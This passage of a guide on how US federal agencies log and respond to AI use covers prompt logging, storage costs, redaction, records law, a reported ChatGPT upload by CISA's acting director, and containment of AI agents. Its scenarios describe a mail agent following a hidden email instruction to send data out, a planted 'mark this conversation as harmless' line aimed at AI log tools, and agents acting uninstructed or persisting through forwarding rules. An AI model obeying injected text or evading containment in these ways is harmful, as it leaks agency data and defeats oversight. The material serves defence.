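- agents' decisions and actions
- model lineage, which means the history of the model behind an answer, such as its version and any further training.

The log should record enough context for an analyst to tell normal use from prompt manipulation or an attempt to bypass the model's guardrails.

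Barmettler writes that agencies "should" log these things. Barmettler's company, Swish, sells assessments of readiness for M-26-14, and other coverage doesn't corroborate the list. Edwards says the architecture treats AI as a tool for logging, and so does Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*. A team should check the wording in CISA's document before copying the list into a plan.

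It is also unclear whether the list is legally binding. CISA (2026) introduced the architecture as an "outcome-driven guide", but Vought wrote that agencies "must adhere to the reference architecture". The most natural reading is that agencies have to follow the framework but have some freedom over its details. Prompt logging would then be strongly advised but not required, since the memorandum's minimum baseline doesn't include it. An agency that decides against logging prompts would be wise to explain why in the plan, which OMB and CISA will see.

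### A record for one prompt and one agent action

The table uses invented values to show what a useful record might contain for two events. In the first, the contracting officer pastes a page of a bid evaluation into an approved chatbot. In the second, the analyst's overnight mail agent makes a web request after reading 40 messages.

| Field | The officer's prompt | The agent's web request |
|---|---|---|
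| Event and links | Event 1 in conversation 77 | Event 9 in task 31, following event 8 |
| Time | 10:14:07 | 02:03:41 |
| Who acted | The officer, through an agency account | The mail agent, on the analyst's behalf |
| Where it ran | Agency laptop | Vendor's server |
| Permission used | Membership of the chatbot group | The token's reference number, scope and expiry, but never the token |
| Software | Chatbot edition, model version, version of the system prompt | The same, plus the agent's version |
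| Data read | No attachment; two retrieved passages, with file, version and label | 40 messages, listed in event 8 |
| Data sent | 3,100 characters; hash; pointer to the stored text | 1,900 bytes; hash; pointer to the stored text |
| Recipient | The provider, under the agency's contract | The outside address, and the account there if known |
| Controls | DLP warned the officer, who continued | A fixed rule allowed it; nobody approved it |
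| Result | Reply delivered; pointer to its text | The outside server accepted the request |
| Stated reason | None | The agent's explanation, marked as unverified |

A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even one letter gives a different one. The pointer lets the agency keep the text in a separate store with tighter access controls than the rest of the record.

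The "result" field needs care because a control may act after the model has answered. *AI Security Event Logging*, by Prediction Guard, a vendor of AI controls, recommends recording whether a reply that broke a policy reached the user. If it didn't, the agency can study the blocked attempt, but the prompt still reached the model.

An agent's explanation of its own action can be wrong, particularly if a hidden instruction has misled it. Zorz reports that when agencies use AI to analyse logs, CISA treats the output as derived data, not as an authoritative record of events. An agent's explanation likewise belongs in the record as a clue, alongside the mail service and network logs of what the agent did.

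No single system can fill in every field. CISA advises collecting logs as close to the original source as practical. For the officer's prompt, that is the chatbot's audit log. The mail service has the best record of what the agent read, and a proxy or sidecar on the agent's connection has the best record of what it sent. *Priority logs for SIEM ingestion*, official Australian guidance on which logs to collect first, puts EDR first in a rough order. That order suits intrusions into computers, but a team investigating a vendor-hosted agent should start with the service logs.

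### Finding out which data left

Suppose a competitor learns the prices in the bid evaluation. The officer's record shows that 3,100 characters went to the provider, but the pasted page had no label and the prompt had no attachment. Without the stored text, an investigator can't tell whether the characters came from the evaluation or from a press release. If the officer had uploaded the file instead, its identifier and version would have shown the source, even without the stored text.

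Data left the agency through the mail agent in two transfers. All 40 messages left when the agent read them, because it runs on its vendor's server. The agency accepted that transfer when it approved the connector. The agent later sent 1,900 bytes in a web request to an outside address that nobody had approved. An investigator who treats the two transfers as one event will either miss the unauthorised one or report all 40 messages as stolen.

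The outsider could have received no more than the 1,900 bytes, which hold about 300 words of plain English, or perhaps three times as much if the agent compressed the text first. That is far less than 40 messages but plenty for a list of passwords. Investigators could read the stored text to see what the agent sent, unless the agent had encrypted it.

The links between events matter as much as the text. If the agent was running ten tasks at two in the morning, a list of reads and a separate list of web requests wouldn't show which reads fed which request. A log of only the agent's final to-do list wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. If each record includes the task number and the previous event, the investigator can trace the request back to the 40 messages, and then to the email that carried the hidden instruction.

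Mismatched clocks can also make it hard to establish the order of events. If the mail service's clock is three minutes ahead of the proxy's, the agent can appear to have sent the data before reading it. M-26-14 requires consistently accurate timestamps, synchronised to a source the agency can trace.

The test with an invented phrase can check all this before a leak, provided the person searching the logs doesn't know which route the phrase took. Barmettler reports CISA's warning that a connected source can still fail because events arrive late, fields are missing, or the data is stored where nobody can search it. A dashboard that shows a green light for each source won't reveal these faults.

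### Storage for an agency of 20,000

Cost is the usual objection to keeping full text. Suppose 20,000 staff each send 20 prompts a day to approved services, over 250 working days a year. For half the prompts, an assistant retrieves passages from agency files, and one prompt in 20 includes an upload. The agency also has 2,000 AI agents that each take 500 actions a day. A record without text takes 2 kilobytes. All these figures are invented, and an agency can substitute its own.

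| Item | Number per day | Size of each | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt records without text | 400,000 | 2 KB | 0.2 TB |
| Agent records without text | 1,000,000 | 2 KB | 0.5 TB |
| **Total without text** | | | **0.7 TB** |
| Text of prompts and replies | 400,000 | 5 KB | 0.5 TB |
| Retrieved passages | 200,000 | 20 KB | 1 TB |
| Uploaded files | 20,000 | 1 MB | 5 TB |
| Text that agents read and send | 1,000,000 | 20 KB | 5 TB |
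| **Total with text** | | | **12.2 TB** |

Cost is a weak reason to discard the text of chatbot conversations. Logs with full text take up about 17 times as much space as logs without it, but a year's worth would still fit on one large hard drive. Search platforms cost much more than drives and often charge by the amount of data they take in. At an assumed $4 a gigabyte, the agency would pay about $2,800 a year without text and $48,800 with it, or roughly $2.40 per employee.

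Agents can change the result. A model has no memory of earlier steps unless the software sends them again, so each request to the model may repeat everything that came before. If a task has *n* steps and each adds *s* bytes of new text, then:

- storing only the new text takes *n* × *s*
- storing every complete request takes *s* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2
- the second is (*n* + 1)/2 times as large as the first.

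For a task of 100 steps, the multiple is 50.5, so the agents' 5 terabytes become about 250, and the search platform's charge for them rises from $20,000 to about $1 million. The multiple is lower for the many agents that shorten their history as they go. Agencies can avoid this duplication by storing each piece of text once and listing, for each step, the pieces the model received. Investigators can still reconstruct exactly what the model had received when it acted.

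The agency can save more by not copying its own files. If the file store keeps old versions, the log can record a file's identifier and version number instead of the 1 terabyte of retrieved passages and most of the uploads. But if the store overwrites old versions, the identifier may lead to a document that has since changed.

Not all of the logged data has to be immediately searchable, either. Zorz reports that CISA separates logs that analysts need to search immediately from logs that can sit in cheaper storage, and from evidence that nobody should be able to alter. CISA also cautions against keeping the only permanent copy of logs in security information and event management (SIEM) software, the platform on which a SOC searches logs and receives alerts. Processing logs on their way into the platform can remove detail, which is lost permanently if there is no other copy. For AI use, the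 SIEM needs the short records, and the text can be stored elsewhere until someone needs to read it.

### Full text, redacted text, hashes or metadata

A store of every prompt would be among the most sensitive collections the agency owns. It would hold draft decisions, bid evaluations, medical questions and access keys, sorted by person and date. An intruder could take all of it from one place instead of searching hundreds of shared folders. Vought anticipated the general problem and asked CISA to include guidance on preventing logs from unlawfully capturing or exposing data, and on protecting sensitive log data. But the memorandum doesn't settle how much of a prompt to keep.

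| What the agency keeps | Could it confirm that the bid evaluation left? | What a thief would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes, even if the officer had reworded it | Everything staff typed and received | Creates a second copy of the agency's secrets |
| Redacted text | Usually, since the judgements about bidders remain | Most of the meaning, with fewer names and numbers | May remove the very data the investigator needs to identify |
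| Hashes | Only if the officer sent an exact copy and the investigator has the original | Little, if the agency protects the key | One changed letter defeats the match |
| Metadata only | No, unless a file label or identifier went with the text | Who used which service, when and how much | Can't tell a bid evaluation from a press release |

Redaction software misses some sensitive data. The invented agency's staff send 100 million prompts a year. If 0.1% contain a Social Security number and the software finds 95% of those, 5,000 prompts with Social Security numbers remain in a store that everyone believes is clean. The agency therefore has to guard the redacted store almost as carefully as the full text.

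Redaction can also obstruct the investigation. If an employee pastes a list of benefit claimants into the wrong service, the agency needs the names to warn those people, but the software has removed them from the log. If the software always replaces the same number with the same code, an investigator can at least count the people on the list.

Access keys and passwords are an exception, and software should always remove them from the log. An investigator needs to know which key leaked so that someone can cancel it, but a reference to the key is enough.

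Plain hashes protect short, predictable data poorly. One modern graphics card can hash all billion possible nine-digit numbers in seconds, so a thief could recover every Social Security number from a list of plain hashes. A keyed hash mixes in a secret that the agency stores elsewhere, so a thief without the secret can't test guesses. Hashing overlapping runs of words, as fingerprinting software does, lets an investigator find a copied paragraph inside a longer prompt, but not a summary of it.

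Metadata that includes labels and file identifiers can identify the type of data in uploads, retrieved passages and messages that an agent reads, without recording any of the content. It can't do this for text that people paste or retype, which is how they are most likely to leak something through a chatbot.

Most agencies should keep metadata, labels and keyed hashes for every approved service. They should also log full text where a leak would do real harm and the other evidence would be weakest, which includes chatbots authorised for controlled unclassified information (CUI) and agents that can both read internal data and send data out. A public-affairs office that uses a chatbot only on published reports doesn't need full-text logs. Redacted text is a reasonable compromise for services in between, as long as nobody treats it as harmless.

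Deciding how long to keep the text is harder. A short period limits what a thief could take, but leaks often come to light months later. M-26-14 sets its six-month and one-year minimums for "retained logs" but doesn't specify whether the text of a prompt is part of the log. An agency that wants to delete text after 60 days and keep the metadata for a year should put that choice in its logging plan, so that OMB and CISA can object before a leak.

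### Limiting who can read the text

SOC analysts can do most of their daily work with the short records. If an alert justifies seeing more, an analyst can cite a case number and request one conversation, and a second person can approve access that expires after a day or two. Level 4 of the maturity model includes such temporary access, along with two approvals before anyone disposes of old logs. Agencies have no initial deadline for reaching Level 4, but stored prompts warrant these protections from the start.

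The system should also record who opens each conversation, and someone outside the SOC should review that record. Otherwise a curious administrator could read a colleague's questions about a divorce without anyone noticing. If staff can look up conversations by an employee's name, the agency's privacy office needs to check whether the Privacy Act requires a public notice describing the system.

Alerts that quote prompts would defeat these limits, because copies of the prompts would spread to emails and tickets. Barmettler describes CISA's remedy as a controlled enforcement point that applies redaction and sharing decisions before data moves on. Sending the pointer instead of the quoted prompt has much the same effect for AI logs.

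M-26-14 requires agencies to supply logs, as far as the law allows, when CISA or the FBI asks for them during a known or suspected compromise. A request for a week of chatbot logs might cover thousands of conversations unrelated to the attack, so it helps if the agency can select logs by account, service and time.

Text logs also preserve any hidden instructions that attackers have sent, which ordinary logs mostly don't. If a SOC uses an AI tool to search these logs, the tool could read an instruction such as "mark this conversation as harmless" and follow it. CISA's rules for AI in logging work can help limit this risk. According to Barmettler, they require that AI outputs stay traceable to the source records and not alter evidence, and that people stay involved in consequential actions. An AI search tool with read-only access and no outside connection can still miss an attack, but it can't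 delete the evidence or send it anywhere.

### When an AI log becomes a federal record

Agencies can't simply delete AI logs when the security team has finished with them, because an agency may destroy federal records only when an approved schedule allows it. The National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) explained how this rule applies to AI in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, the day after CISA's architecture came out.

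Whether material from an AI platform is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, for instance whether staff rely on it for a decision, circulate it or save it in an agency system for official use. Using the platform doesn't by itself create a record. NARA gives the example of an agency that keeps an audit trail of everything its staff do on an AI platform. The trail isn't a record merely because the agency keeps it, but when the security department extracts one employee's activity and uses it in an investigation, that extract becomes a record and belongs in the case file.

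Two copies of the same prompt can fall under different retention rules. The copy in the general log may be a non-record, which the agency can delete once M-26-14's retention period ends, but the agency must keep the copy in an investigation file for as long as that file's schedule requires. The team should copy what it needs into the investigation file before automatic deletion removes the original.

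For logs that do become records, NARA points to existing schedules. Item 020 of General Records Schedule 3.1 covers certain user logs from web-based AI tools, and items 030 and 031 of Schedule 3.2 cover system access records. Both schedules apply once an agency has brought the logs into its system and used them in its business. Agencies can destroy "transitory" records, which they need for less than 180 days, as soon as they no longer need them. Security logs don't fit this category well, because M-26-14 requires agencies to be able to retrieve them for a year.

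NARA's approach leaves a good deal unrecorded because it doesn't regard text that merely sits on a third-party platform such as ChatGPT as necessarily "received" by the agency. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies which create no records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. Their concern is accountability rather than leaks, but it also affects the choice of what to log. If an official asks a chatbot which grant applications to reject, a metadata-only log will show an inspector general that a conversation took place but not what the official asked.

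NARA's guidance covers only the Federal Records Act. A court case can require an agency to preserve prompts that are not federal records, so the agency needs to be able to suspend deletion of log entries for particular people or dates.

### Logs that the provider holds

For most approved services, the provider creates the log and the agency gets a copy on the provider's terms. In 2023, Chinese hackers read email at the State Department and other organisations through Microsoft's cloud. The department noticed because it had paid for a more detailed log that many other customers lacked. CISA later announced that Microsoft would turn on expanded logs for all agencies using its Purview audit service, whatever their licence, and keep logs for 180 days by default instead of 90.

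That default still doesn't satisfy M-26-14. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a 180-day log falls just short of the searchable minimum and about half a year short of the retrievable one. The agency has to extend the setting or export the log before the provider deletes it. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* recommends 90 to 180 days of readily searchable storage, plus longer-term retention, but 90 days is only about half the searchable minimum for a federal customer.

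The Microsoft guidance also shows that what an agency logs depends on how it configures each service. Administrators can capture prompts, replies, the volume of text processed and the results of content filters. For agents built in Copilot Studio, they can capture conversations and calls to outside tools. Separate settings control these logs, and an administrator has to direct each service's logs to the central workspace. An agency that turns on only one setting may record the chatbot's prompts but none of the agents' actions.

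Before relying on a provider's log, the team should establish:

- which fields it contains, and whether retrieved passages are among them
- how long an event takes to appear
- whether the agency can export everything in a usable format, including after the contract ends
- which of the provider's staff can read or change it
- whether users can remove conversations from it by deleting their chat history.

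Comparing the provider's log with the proxy's can reveal lost events and the use of personal accounts. For a similar comparison, Microsoft suggests sending network records of AI use, including shadow AI, to the SIEM alongside the logs from approved services.

When an employee uses a personal AI account, the agency has no log to export. The employee can usually view, download or delete the chat history.

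## Responding when data has gone to an AI service

In summer 2025 CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, reportedly uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. The documents weren't classified, but CISA's parent department had to find out what he had sent to an outside company.

### What officials said and what CISA said

Politico broke the story of Gottumukkala's uploads to ChatGPT on 27 January 2026. Its account relies on four unnamed officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. Mediaite's *Trump’s Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT* reports that DHS was blocking ChatGPT for all its employees when Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025, and that Gottumukkala soon asked CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer for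 special access and received it. It also reports that the uploads set off several automated security alerts and that DHS began an internal review.

CISA's director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, gave a milder account in a statement to MeriTalk, where Hansen compared it with Politico's.

| Point | Officials, as Politico reported them | CISA's side |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Gottumukkala asked for special access soon after arriving | Gottumukkala had permission, "with DHS controls in place" |
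| Extent | Sensitive contracting documents, with several alerts | Use was "short-term and limited" |
| Latest date | Alerts as late as the first week of August | Last use in mid-July, under a temporary exception |

In the remarks that Hansen quotes, CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala used ChatGPT but neither confirmed nor denied the uploads.

The two dates are about three weeks apart, and both could be right. Some monitoring tools search stored logs in batches, so an alert can appear well after the upload that caused it. But if Gottumukkala was still uploading files in August, CISA's date is wrong and the use may have continued after the exception ended. Checking the proxy's record of connections to ChatGPT would probably settle this in a few minutes.

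On 5 February, Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions and asked for answers by 19 February. In one, he requested an unredacted copy of the internal review and its findings. According to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*, DHS was investigating whether the uploads had harmed government security.

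### Why the alerts didn't stop the uploads

According to the officials, CISA's controls detected the uploads but did not prevent them. The default block would have prevented them, but this user had an exception. An alert was still valuable because without one, DHS might never have known which files to worry about.

An agency can keep some controls in place for people who hold exceptions. Its browser DLP can let them type questions into a chatbot but block file uploads. The agency can also block any file that contains the words "for official use only", which is about the easiest pattern for a DLP rule to detect. Across a whole department, that rule would interrupt a lot of harmless work because so many old documents carry the marking, but the interruptions would be tolerable for the few people who hold exceptions.

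An analyst may hesitate to pursue an alert about the head of the agency, so such alerts should also go to someone who doesn't work for that person, such as the inspector general. In this case, the review took place at department level, above CISA.

### Turning Grassley's questions into a procedure

Grassley wrote the questions for congressional oversight, but most of them are also what a response team needs to ask. The team needs a different order, and a few steps that the letter leaves out:

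1. Save the evidence. The team suspends automatic deletion of the relevant logs and exports the chat history. If the account is personal, it needs the employee's help, and should ask the employee not to tidy up first. Deleting the conversation could destroy the agency's best evidence while the provider still has copies.
2. List what went out. Grassley asked for both a list and copies of the documents. The team can compare the alerts with the chat history and then open each file, looking for tracked changes and hidden columns. Pasted text and typed questions belong on the list too.
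3. Establish the permission. This means finding out who approved the access, why, for how long and with what written guidance. Grassley asked separately for the permitted scope and the actual scope, which is a good habit because the difference between them may be the violation.
4. Find out who else could see the material. The employee may have shared a link to the conversation, stayed signed in on a home computer or connected another service to the account.
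5. Ask the provider to delete the material, and keep its reply.
6. Check whether the use continued. Grassley asked about this directly. The team should search the proxy and sign-in records after the last known upload instead of relying on the employee's memory. It should also check everyone else with the same exception, since CISA had granted it to "some employees".
7. Write up the findings, including anything the team couldn't establish.

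The team should act on the list before finishing it. If the second file contains a password, someone should change the password before anyone opens the third.

### What a provider's deletion can guarantee

Grassley asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the documents and, if not, why not. An agency should make this request on the first day. With an approved service, the agency is the customer and can cite its contract. With a personal account, the provider may take instructions only from the account holder, so the employee has to make the request or authorise it.

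The request should identify the account, the dates and the file names, without attaching the documents again or explaining why they are sensitive. It should ask about each kind of copy separately, because "we have deleted your data" may refer only to the conversation in the account:

- Backups may keep the text until they expire, so the agency should ask for the date.
- Staff or contractors who review conversations for safety may have their own copies.
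- A memory feature can keep facts from a conversation after the user deletes it.
- Training data is a separate store, so if the account's settings allowed training, the agency should ask the provider to keep the text out of future training runs. A model that has already trained on it is unlikely to repeat word for word a document it saw once, though nobody can guarantee that it won't.

The court order in the New York Times case was in force that summer. If Gottumukkala was using a consumer account and had deleted the conversations in July, OpenAI would probably have had to keep them anyway.

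Even complete deletion doesn't prove that nobody read the text beforehand, and the agency can't inspect the provider's systems. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI agents, similarly warns that "disclosure cannot always be undone". Deletion is still useful because it leaves less for a later intruder to steal.

The agency should plan as though the information has been disclosed. It can replace an access key in minutes, but it can't replace a bidder's prices, so if those leak, the contracting officer may have to consider whether the competition is still fair.

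### Federal reporting duties

FISMA's definition of an incident includes violations of "security policies, security procedures, or acceptable use policies", as well as events that jeopardise information "without lawful authority". NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) quotes the definition in a footnote. An employee who pastes a bid evaluation into a forbidden chatbot has therefore caused an incident, even though no attacker was involved.

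If the agency allowed the upload, the employee may not have violated any policy, and the agency could argue that the disclosure had lawful authority. But if the exception covered only public information, uploading nonpublic data is an incident. An agency that grants exceptions orally may be unable to tell which of these happened, which is reason enough to put their scope in writing.

Several duties can apply to the same upload:

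| What the agency finds | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| A possible compromise of a federal system's confidentiality | Report it to CISA within one hour of the agency's security team identifying it |
| A "major incident", as OMB defines it | Notify Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one occurred |
| CUI | Follow the agency's procedure for reporting and investigating misuse, plus any special rules for that category |
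| Source selection information | Tell the contracting officer, who determines whether the disclosure affects the award |
| Personal information | Tell the privacy office, which assesses the risk of harm and whether to notify the people concerned |
| Classified information | Hand the case to the security office, and don't forward the file to anyone |

The one-hour reporting deadline applies even if the agency hasn't finished investigating. The agency can report what it knows and correct it later. It doesn't need to report every misuse of a chatbot to CISA. For example, pasting a published press release into an unapproved service may break the agency's rules, but it doesn't compromise anything confidential.

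OMB's 2017 breach policy, M-17-12, defines a breach of personal information to include cases where an unauthorised person "potentially accesses" it, so an agency can't dismiss an upload just because it has no proof that anyone at the provider read it. The agency decides separately whether to notify the people affected, based on how sensitive the information is and how likely someone is to misuse it. OMB has also treated a breach involving 100,000 or more people as a major incident, and one spreadsheet can hold that many names.

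In its fiscal 2025 guidance, OMB also told agencies and CISA to supply incident data in a machine-readable format. OMB had not issued fiscal 2026 guidance by September, so a team should confirm the current thresholds and forms with CISA and its own privacy office before it needs them.

### CISA's alert on attackers' agents

An upload to a chatbot is finished by the time anyone investigates it, but an agent or connector may still be sending data, so responders work in a different order.

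CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) concerns software that attackers use to have AI agents carry out stages of an intrusion. It names ARTEX, PentAGI and three other frameworks. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving them, including some at federal civilian agencies. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, dates the alert to 30 November. Eddy (2026) covered it on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reporting that CISA wanted tighter access controls and advance authorisation.

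According to CISA, these frameworks use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as human attackers, but work faster and against more targets. Much of the advice is therefore familiar, such as patching promptly and exposing fewer systems to the internet. The part about response asks agencies to:

- designate people who may carry out containment actions that the agency has approved and tested in advance
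- rehearse plans for several kinds of incident, including abuse of API permissions and exposed credentials
- practise collecting evidence quickly, including disk images and copies of a computer's memory.

The alert sets no target time for containment, and it doesn't tell an agency how to stop an agent of its own.

Advance approval applies just as well to an agency's own agents. The alert's detection advice is harder to reuse because CISA recommends watching for high-volume bursts of activity, and the analyst's mail agent produces those every night. CISA also suggests looking for outgoing traffic that departs from a system's normal operations, which is more useful if the team has already listed where the agent should connect.

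The two problems can overlap. If an attacker steals the mail agent's token, the agency has to remove the intruder as well as shut down the agent. Revoking the token helps with both, but the team must also find out how the attacker got it.

### Advice on an agency's own agents

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their October 2026 guide mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say it may also apply to those that deploy them. The guide defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or oversight.

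That definition excludes a mail agent that follows an instruction hidden in an email, because NIST, NSA and CISA count prompt injection as an instruction even though it comes from an attacker. It would include a coding agent that uploads a folder to an outside site because that seemed the quickest way to fix a bug, if the upload broke its operator's rules. The response team may not know at first which kind of case it has. It should contain both in the same way and classify the case later, when the classification will affect the repair. The team has to find and remove the hostile text after an injection, but there may be no such text behind an uninstructed action, and the agent could do the same thing again with clean input.

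OpenAI, which sells agents, divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, while revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way.

The best first action depends on where the agent runs:

| What is sending data | First action | What may continue |
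|---|---|---|
| Connector or agent on a vendor's server | Revoke its token and approval at the mail or file service | The vendor's use of data it has already fetched |
| Coding agent on a laptop | Block the agent's connections, or isolate the laptop through EDR | Jobs it started on other machines |
| Agent on an agency server | Cut its egress at the firewall or sidecar | Transfers through other services it has already set in motion |
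| Browser extension | Remove it through central browser management | Copies in the extension maker's cloud |

### Containing the mail agent

Suppose the mail agent has read 40 messages and begun sending pieces of them to an unknown address. The agency can't cut the agent's outgoing connection because the agent runs on the vendor's server.

The team should first revoke the agent's token at the mail service and remove the connector's approval. Removing the approval matters because many services issue two tokens, a short-lived one that opens the mailbox and a longer-lived one used to obtain replacements. If the team cancels only the short-lived token, the agent may have a new one within minutes, and if it cancels only the longer-lived token, the agent may be able to keep reading until the short-lived one expires, often after about an hour. Using short-lived tokens that expire after ten minutes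 would shorten that delay to ten minutes. The team can confirm that access has ended by watching the mail service's audit log for further reads.

Revoking the agent's access stops it from taking more messages, but it still has the first 40. Only the vendor can stop it from sending those, so the agency needs an emergency contact who can suspend the agent at night. The agency should have the telephone number before an incident, because looking for it during one would delay the suspension. The vendor should also preserve its logs and the agent's memory.

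When an agent runs on the agency's own equipment, the agency can block its outbound traffic at once, then revoke its credentials, stop the task and any other agents it has started, and isolate the machine if the agent may have changed it. Isolating a laptop through EDR is usually better than switching it off, which erases the contents of its memory.

Agencies have to protect the logs before an incident happens. ASD's ACSC recommends denying agents write access to the logs and holding any deletion request until a person has reviewed it.

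### Evidence first or shutdown first

NIST, NSA and CISA say that organisations should apply the ten practices in the October guide continuously throughout an incident. The guide lists collecting evidence fifth and shutting down unwanted activity sixth. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) joins these two with the word "then", which makes the list look like a strict sequence.

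Following the order literally while CUI is leaving would be a mistake. Ending the agent's process can destroy its working memory, including the text that misled it, which is a good reason to delay a full shutdown. But cutting the agent's connection or revoking its token destroys very little, so the team can do that first to stop the data, then copy the memory and session files, and end the process last. If the team can't block the connection without ending the process, it should shut the agent down and accept the loss of evidence.

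### Authority to act at two in the morning

The argument for approving blocks in advance rests mostly on how much data can leave while an analyst waits for permission. Suppose an agent on an agency server sends 1,900 bytes, about 300 words, to an unapproved address every ten seconds. The analyst on duty notices immediately but has to wake the system's owner for permission to block the traffic.

| Time until someone blocks the agent | Requests sent | Data sent | Approximate words |
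|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes, with advance approval | 12 | 22,800 bytes | 3,600 |
| 45 minutes, while the analyst finds the owner | 270 | 513,000 bytes | 81,000 |

These numbers are invented, and a faster agent could send everything in the first ten seconds. Advance approval limits leaks that are slow or repeated, but it does much less against a single large transfer. For that, the agency has to rely on egress limits already in force.

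An approval needs to be specific enough for a tired analyst to use. For the mail agent, it might allow the SOC analyst on duty to revoke the agent's token for up to 12 hours, without asking anyone, if the agent contacts an unlisted address or reads outside its folder. It should also name whom to notify afterwards and who can restore access. Someone also has to test that the analyst can revoke the token, because an analyst may have the authority to do so but lack the administrator rights.

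The actions approved in advance should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. A false alarm about the mail agent makes someone's to-do list late, but one about an agent that processes benefit claims may leave people unpaid. The claims agent therefore needs a narrower action, such as blocking only the new destination while the agent continues its other work.

Software can take some of these actions itself. ASD's ACSC recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI would limit automated responses to well-bounded actions that people have approved beforehand, and leave material or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. OpenAI's narrower rule suits most agencies better, because agents often behave unexpectedly without doing harm.

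### Tracing what the agent reached

Once the transfer has stopped, the team has to establish what the agent read, sent and changed. OpenAI bases an incident's severity on the effects the agent completed and the harm still possible, so an attempt the firewall blocked ranks below a successful transfer. The blocked attempt is still worth investigating, because the next one may use an address the firewall allows.

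The team should trace credentials separately. If one of the 40 messages contained a password, the team should change it and then check whether anyone has used it since the agent read the message. The team should also investigate every system that a stranger signed in to with that password.

The team also has to look for anything the agent left behind. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to map the ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission. An agent that can change mailbox settings could have created a rule that forwards new mail to an outside address, and that rule would keep working after the team revoked every token. A coding agent could have left a scheduled job or created a new access key.

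### Restarting the agent

NIST, NSA and CISA want organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work. For the mail agent, that includes removing the hostile email from the mailbox, because the agent may otherwise read it again the following night. The vendor also has to clear any copy of the instruction from the agent's memory. ASD's ACSC recommends being able to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved properly.

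The agency can use a drill to find weaknesses in its response. OpenAI suggests rehearsing an attempted transfer of sensitive data before giving agents broad autonomy. A team could plant a document containing an invented phrase, have a test agent send it repeatedly to a server the agency controls, and time how long the phrase keeps arriving after the first alert. The team should run the drill at night at least once, without telling the vendor's emergency contact beforehand.
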